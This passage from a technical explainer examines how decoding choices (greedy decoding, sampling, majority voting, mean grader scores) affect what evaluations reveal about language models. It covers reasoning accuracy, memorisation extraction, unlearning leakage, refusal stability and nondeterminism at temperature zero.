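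Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the output's probability. Accuracy on GSM8K then fell to 59.9%, barely above greedy decoding, probably because probable outputs already turn up more often among the draws, so weighting them by probability counts it twice. In the worked example, each draw adds an average of 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 to X's total and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 to Y's, so Y only ties with X despite having 80% of the probability. With length-normalised probabilities, which were nearly the same for every output, accuracy was 74.1%.

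A vote has its own limits as a measure of the model's judgement. The PaLM draws used a temperature of 0.7 and top-k sampling with k = 40, so the vote estimated each answer's share under those settings, not under the model's unmodified probabilities. The reasoning shown with a winning answer may also be arbitrary. The procedure in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) picks the most common answer and then returns a random solution that reached it.

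The number of draws matters too. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over $K$ independent draws returns the most probable answer with probability at least

$$1 - (n-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the leading answer's margin over the next one. In the example, the margin is 0.60, and 40 draws are enough for more than 99.9% certainty. If two answers had probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, the formula would require about 2,400 draws for 95% certainty.

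More draws give a better estimate of the answer the model favours, but that answer may be wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.4, a single draw is right 30% of the time, but a vote over very many draws is almost always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes over 64 samples with single samples on hard science questions, and found that voting hurt small models on most of the problems. The vote can still be a good measure of the model's judgement, because on those problems the judgement itself was wrong.

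### When answers are too varied to count

Counting works poorly when the answer is a program or a proof, because two correct ones rarely match word for word. Arzhantsev and colleagues handle this by combining the traces before the model writes its answer. Their method rests on the fact that, for a whole number $K$, the answer's total probability raised to the power $K$ is an average over $K$ independent traces:

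$$m(a \mid x)^K = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

In its simplest form, the decoder works as follows:

1. Sample $K$ reasoning traces independently.
2. For each possible next token of the answer, multiply the probabilities it has after each of the traces.
3. Rescale the products so that they add up to one, and draw a token.
4. Add that token to the answer after every trace, and repeat until the answer is complete.

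Suppose the next token is either 7 or 8, and that 7 has a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.6 after another. The decoder multiplies the probabilities to get 0.54 for 7 and 0.04 for 8, then rescales them to sum to 1, so it picks 7 about 93% of the time. Because it rescales at each token, it only approximates sampling whole outputs in proportion to the product of their probabilities, for the same reason that sampling with a temperature doesn't draw from the power distribution.

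They tested the method on Qwen3 models, with 32 traces per problem. The figures for Qwen3-8B are:

| Benchmark | One random draw | Majority vote | Combined traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 84.5% | 93.2% | 92.4–92.8% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 84.0% | 85.4% | 86.0–87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 29.6% | 30.9% | 34.3–34.9% |

Voting did best on maths, where a program can check whether two answers are equivalent. Combining the traces did better on code.

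Part of the gain from voting on maths may arise because a vote can succeed even when only some of the outputs finish. A single draw's accuracy rose from 28.5% with a limit of 2,048 tokens to 62.3% with 4,096 and 84.5% with 8,192, so many outputs were probably cut off at the lower limits.

### How often do the greedy and majority answers differ?

Wang, Wei and colleagues report accuracies, not how often the greedy answer differed from the majority answer, but the accuracies set limits. On GSM8K, greedy decoding was right on 56.5% of problems and voting on 74.4%, so their answers must have differed on at least 17.9%. Both must also have been right, and so have agreed, on at least 30.9% of problems. They therefore differed on at most 69.1%. The same arithmetic gives these ranges for PaLM-540B:

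| Benchmark | Greedy | Majority of 40 | Answers differed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9–69.1% |
| SVAMP | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6–34.4% |
| MultiArith | 94.7% | 99.3% | 4.6–6.0% |
| ARC-easy | 95.3% | 96.4% | 1.1–8.3% |

The first three are sets of maths word problems, and ARC-easy is a set of school science questions. The greedy answer nearly always matched the model's usual answer on tests that were easy for the model. On GSM8K, the two differed on more than one problem in six, so the greedy answer was a less reliable guide there.

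These figures are from 2022, and newer models would do much better on the same tests. The Qwen3-8B results suggest that the gap remains on harder problems, although they compare the vote with a random draw instead of with the greedy answer. On MATH-500, the vote and the random draw must have differed on at least 8.7% of problems.

### What graders' scores leave out

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' responses. A grader might give a score from 1 to 9, and most systems keep only the decoded score. Since there are few possible scores, software can read the probability of each one and calculate the mean score, weighted by probability.

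Suppose a grader's probabilities for scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for one response and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. Greedy decoding gives both a 7, but the mean scores are 7.3 and 6.7, so the first response is rated higher on average. In MBR terms, the decoded score is the best choice if only an exact match counts, and the mean is best if the penalty for an error is its square.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two approaches on pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. They used GPT-4o and three smaller open models as graders, all from 2024. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table gives results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, when the grader scored each response separately. A tie earned half a point.

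| Grader | Explained its reasoning first | Decoded score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Without reasoning, GPT-4o's decoded scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those ties. Since a tie already earns half a point, breaking ties with the mean adds about 3.7 points of the 4.0-point total gain. For Llama, ties account for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The decoded scores seldom favored the wrong response when the means favored the right one. Their main fault was being too coarse to show slight preferences.

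Graders' score distributions were narrower when they reasoned before judging. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it. When graders gave scores and the researchers used the mean, reasoning lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. Reasoning usually helped when graders directly named the better of two responses.

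So reasoning before a verdict doesn't always improve it. But the graders wrote only one explanation per judgement, with greedy decoding, so each score depended on that one explanation. The experiment didn't measure how well graders would do with scores averaged over many explanations.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) report similar results for newer small models. In most runs, the mean score agreed with human ratings better than the decoded score did. They also tried five scoring scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each scale worked best for at least one combination. A grader's verdict therefore depends partly on the scale it is given.

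They then trained a system to combine the verdicts of six graders. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.263 when it received only decoded scores, 0.310 with only mean scores and 0.367 with both. The decoded scores evidently contain some information that the means lack, but discarding the means loses more than discarding the decoded scores.

### When is one decoded answer enough?

As explained earlier, if one string has more than half of the probability, greedy decoding always finds it, and the answer in that string is also the majority answer. Eikema and Aziz argue against using the mode for translation but accept that it makes sense for problems where one output dominates. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, each answer is one token, so greedy decoding returns the most probable answer even if its probability is below one half.

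Greedy decoding can also be more accurate than random sampling on such questions. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and these match how often each answer is right. Greedy decoding is then right 60% of the time, and random sampling 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that greedy decoding is the best strategy under certain conditions. It finds that answers to questions about images are mostly yes or no, numbers, colours, or single words. On more general benchmarks, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding beat the average sampled output on most tests. The exception was AlpacaEval, which uses open-ended instructions.

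The probability of the greedy output can also help identify wrong answers. Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL, a measure based on this probability, and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. G-NLL averaged 0.721, and the best of the measures that needed ten sampled outputs averaged 0.707.

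It worked much better on short answers. When another language model judged correctness, the AUROC was 0.70–0.73 for short phrases and 0.56–0.65 for full sentences, which can be worded in many more ways. For answers that involve reasoning, the share of sampled answers that agree is a useful alternative, and Wang, Wei and colleagues found that it closely tracked accuracy.

It is reasonably safe to read a decoded answer as the model's judgement under these conditions:

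- The answer has essentially one wording, such as a letter, a number or a name.
- One answer has most of the probability.
- The model answers without reasoning first, or most of its reasoning paths lead to the same answer.
- All mistakes cost about the same.

A few random draws at a temperature of one, each with fresh reasoning, can test the second and third conditions. If the greedy answer had half of the probability or less, five draws would all match it at most once in 32 tries. Five draws that all match it are therefore good evidence that it is also the model's most probable answer. If the draws disagree, the share that gives each answer describes the model's judgement better than any single draw does. No two draws of an essay will match, so the test must compare them on a specific question, such as which side the essay takes.

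## What do tests that read one output per prompt miss?

A test that reads one greedy output per prompt misses anything the model does only in its other outputs, which together often have nearly all the probability. The best measurements of this come from memorised training text, where greedy decoding reproduces only a fraction of the passages that sampling can. Greedy tests can also overstate how often users will see a behaviour. On many commercial models of 2026, testers can no longer request greedy decoding.

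### One path among many

A long greedy output usually has only a tiny share of the model's probability. A test that reads only that output is still informative if the model's other outputs behave the same way, but you can't tell from one output whether they do.

Suppose a model has a probability $q$ of revealing a password each time someone uses a certain prompt. The probability that it does so at least once in $n$ independent uses is $1-(1-q)^n$, or about 63% when $q$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 1,000. Repeating a greedy test a thousand times doesn't help, because every run should give the same output, and neither does a majority vote, because it discards rare answers. A thousand random draws would have the same 63% chance of revealing the behaviour, and if it never appeared, the 3/N rule would still put an upper limit of about 0.3% on its probability.

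### Memorised text

The standard test for memorisation gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, decodes the next 50 greedily, and counts the passage as extracted if the result matches the original exactly. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead calculate the probability that sampling would produce the original next 50 tokens. They don't need to draw any samples, because they can run the model once on the whole passage and multiply the probabilities of those 50 tokens. The formula above then gives the chance of seeing the passage in any number of draws.

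In one example, Pythia 12B, an open research model, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage under greedy decoding. The next token of the original was the model's second most probable, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the original text. If it had taken the second most probable token there, every remaining token would have been correct. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the original passage had a probability of 16.2%, so 14 draws give a 90% chance of seeing it. The passage was also more probable than the text greedy decoding produced.

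Even a perfect search for the most probable continuation can miss the original text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the original text has a probability of 14.3% and the greedy continuation 14.8%. Sampling would produce the original about one time in seven, but a perfect search would not return it because the greedy continuation is more probable.

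On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in the training data, Hayes and colleagues found these extraction rates:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling, with unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The last column is an upper bound that nobody would reach in practice. For the smaller model, 4.4% of passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 draws. The rate was 0.3% for emails outside the training data, so chance matches explain little of the 4.4%.

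With few draws, the greedy test overstates extraction. It counts a passage as extracted if greedy decoding reproduces it, even if someone who samples once has only a 5% chance of seeing it. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy rate is 1.3%, but users would need more than 17 draws per passage before that share of passages had at least an even chance of appearing. The greedy test can also rank models wrongly. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo when both models had the same number of draws.

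Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the sampling measure to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token, which a model rarely gives to text it hasn't memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Starting from the book's first few words, they extracted an almost exact copy from that model with deterministic decoding, so one output can be enough to reveal memorisation this strong.

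### Counting near copies

A copy with one changed comma fails an exact-match test, though it raises the same privacy and copyright concerns. The total probability of all near copies is hard to compute because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Random sampling can estimate the total probability, but if it is near 0.1%, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples.

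The *Gatsby* example comes from a March 2026 paper that uses beam search to put a lower bound on this probability:

1. Give the model the first 50 tokens and run beam search with a width of 20, using the probabilities of top-k sampling with k = 40.
2. At the last step, keep all of the candidates, which can number up to 800.
3. Select those within five token edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.
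4. Add up their probabilities.

The total is a lower bound because the search computes each candidate's exact probability and counts no candidate twice. Any near copies it missed could only raise the total. The method takes about as much computation as 20 draws. For one passage and Llama 2 7B, its bound was about 1%. That was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 draws, while 20 draws contained no near copy.

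Beam search suits this task because a memorised passage stays close to the model's top choices. Any token other than the top choice has a probability of at most one half, so a continuation with a total probability of 0.1% can include at most nine such tokens. In the *Gatsby* example, near copies had a combined probability of at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text.

The paper also compared four ways of counting on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

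| Method | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The beam search may have missed some passages, so the sampling figures are lower bounds. Rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training. Allowing small edits increased the greedy count slightly more than switching to sampling did, so greedy tests miss some passages because they require an exact match.

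Litigants frequently cite such research, sometimes for claims it can't support, according to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a law paper, warns that greedy decoding misses large amounts of extraction. Cooper and colleagues add that if it takes thousands of prompts to reproduce a passage once, the practical risk may be limited.

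### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. Benchmarks usually check the result with greedy decoding. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that such checks can falsely indicate success.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how much sampling recovers. They took 200 draws per question and estimated the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ of them. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, an answer scores 1 if it implies the correct one and 0 otherwise, so the result is the chance of at least one correct answer. These are the figures for a small Llama 3.2 model at a temperature of one without truncation:

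| Model | 1 draw | 16 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the answers | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the answers | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

NPO, or negative preference optimisation, is an established unlearning method, and BLUR-NPO is a variant. Most of the rise from 20.6% to 74.5% isn't leaked knowledge, so it makes the unlearning failure look more serious than it is. As the last row shows, a model that never saw the answers also gets 62.2% of them right at least once in 128 draws, presumably through lucky guesses and lenient scoring.

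A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the original model and the retrained one unlearning closes. NPO closes 69% of that gap with one draw and 53% with 128 draws. Sampling therefore reveals knowledge that NPO left behind, but much less than the raw figures suggest. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout.

The same problem affects one of the paper's examples, a question about which bus route replaced route 666 to Hel in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy answers, but each produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 draws. The model retrained without the article also produced 669 at least once in 64 draws.

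Sampling settings also matter. With top-p at 0.2, TOFU leakage barely rose with more draws, even at a temperature of one. At that setting, the decoder keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so it behaves almost greedily. Greedy tests were still useful for comparing methods, because Reisizadeh and colleagues found that sampling ranked the methods in mostly the same order.

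They also propose a method that samples the model during unlearning and trains against the answers that leak. With 128 draws, its rate on TOFU was 4.1%, far below the retrained model's 62.2%, so the training must suppress lucky guesses as well as knowledge. Other work has since used their measure. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), for example, reports it for 64 draws.

### Harmful replies

Greedy results can also be a good guide to sampled ones. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They compared each greedy reply with ten samples at a temperature of 2.0, using truncation to keep the text coherent. When the greedy reply was a harmless answer, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples were harmful, depending on the model. Just over half of the prompts were ones a model should answer, so many of them probably offered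 little opportunity for harm.

Refusals were less stable. When the greedy reply refused, 91.9% of samples on average also refused. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent reply that did not refuse. Howard and colleagues counted these replies whether or not they were harmful.

### Models without a temperature setting

Many commercial models no longer offer a choice between greedy decoding and sampling. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models and found 33 without temperature control. These were 27 OpenAI models from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, five Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 onward, and one Google model. Another 25 models did not accept a seed, the number that makes random draws repeatable.

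Some of the 33 reject requests that set the temperature, while others accept them and ignore the setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. An old test script that sets the temperature to zero could therefore run without an error but record a randomly sampled output as the greedy one.

Testers can still measure how often a behaviour occurs on these models by sending the same prompt many times. The replies are sampled with the provider's own settings, which users also get. But a single reply per prompt is only one random draw, so a mistake in it may be one the model rarely makes.

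### Why temperature zero still varies

A model may return different texts for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A shared server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this changes the token probabilities slightly, which can reverse the ranking of the top two tokens if they are nearly tied, and every later token then follows a different text. A September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies changing server load as the main reason for this variation, because load determines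 batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab also released code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the code gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. But the code is slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) says that serving software has begun to adopt such code, but a user of a commercial service can't assume the service uses it.

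Dai and Fan measured the effect by asking models how many identical items a list contained and recording the length beyond which most answers were wrong. They ran the test five times on each of nine models without temperature control and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero. Sonnet's five results ranged from 370 to 424 items, the widest relative spread of the ten models. Its individual answers agreed across runs no more often than independent random draws would.

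The limits were fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% on the nine other models, because each limit combined many replies. Averages over many replies are therefore easier to reproduce than any single reply. Two models varied by 5% and 12% when the tests started from shorter lists, so the smaller figures may understate the variation.

Agents, which use a model to take actions such as searching the web, are even harder to reproduce. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that one different token can lead to a different search or code edit, and that a website or database can change even when the seed is fixed. Repeating an agent's run also requires saved copies of its inputs and everything its tools returned.

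### Measuring search errors from outside

On the 33 models without temperature control, outsiders can't measure greedy decoding's search errors because they can't get a greedy output. On other shared services, the greedy output and the scores may change between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the variation as a shift in the token probabilities, so it affects scores even when the text stays the same.

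If two outputs' scores differ by less than this shift, their ranking can depend on the server's load. A large difference, such as the three-point gap that Grosse and colleagues found between search methods, should be much less likely to reverse. The cleanest approach is to run an open model on one's own hardware, keep the batch size fixed, and score each output several times to see how much the scores vary. Reports of a search error should include the score difference, so readers can tell whether the error is clear or the scores are nearly tied.
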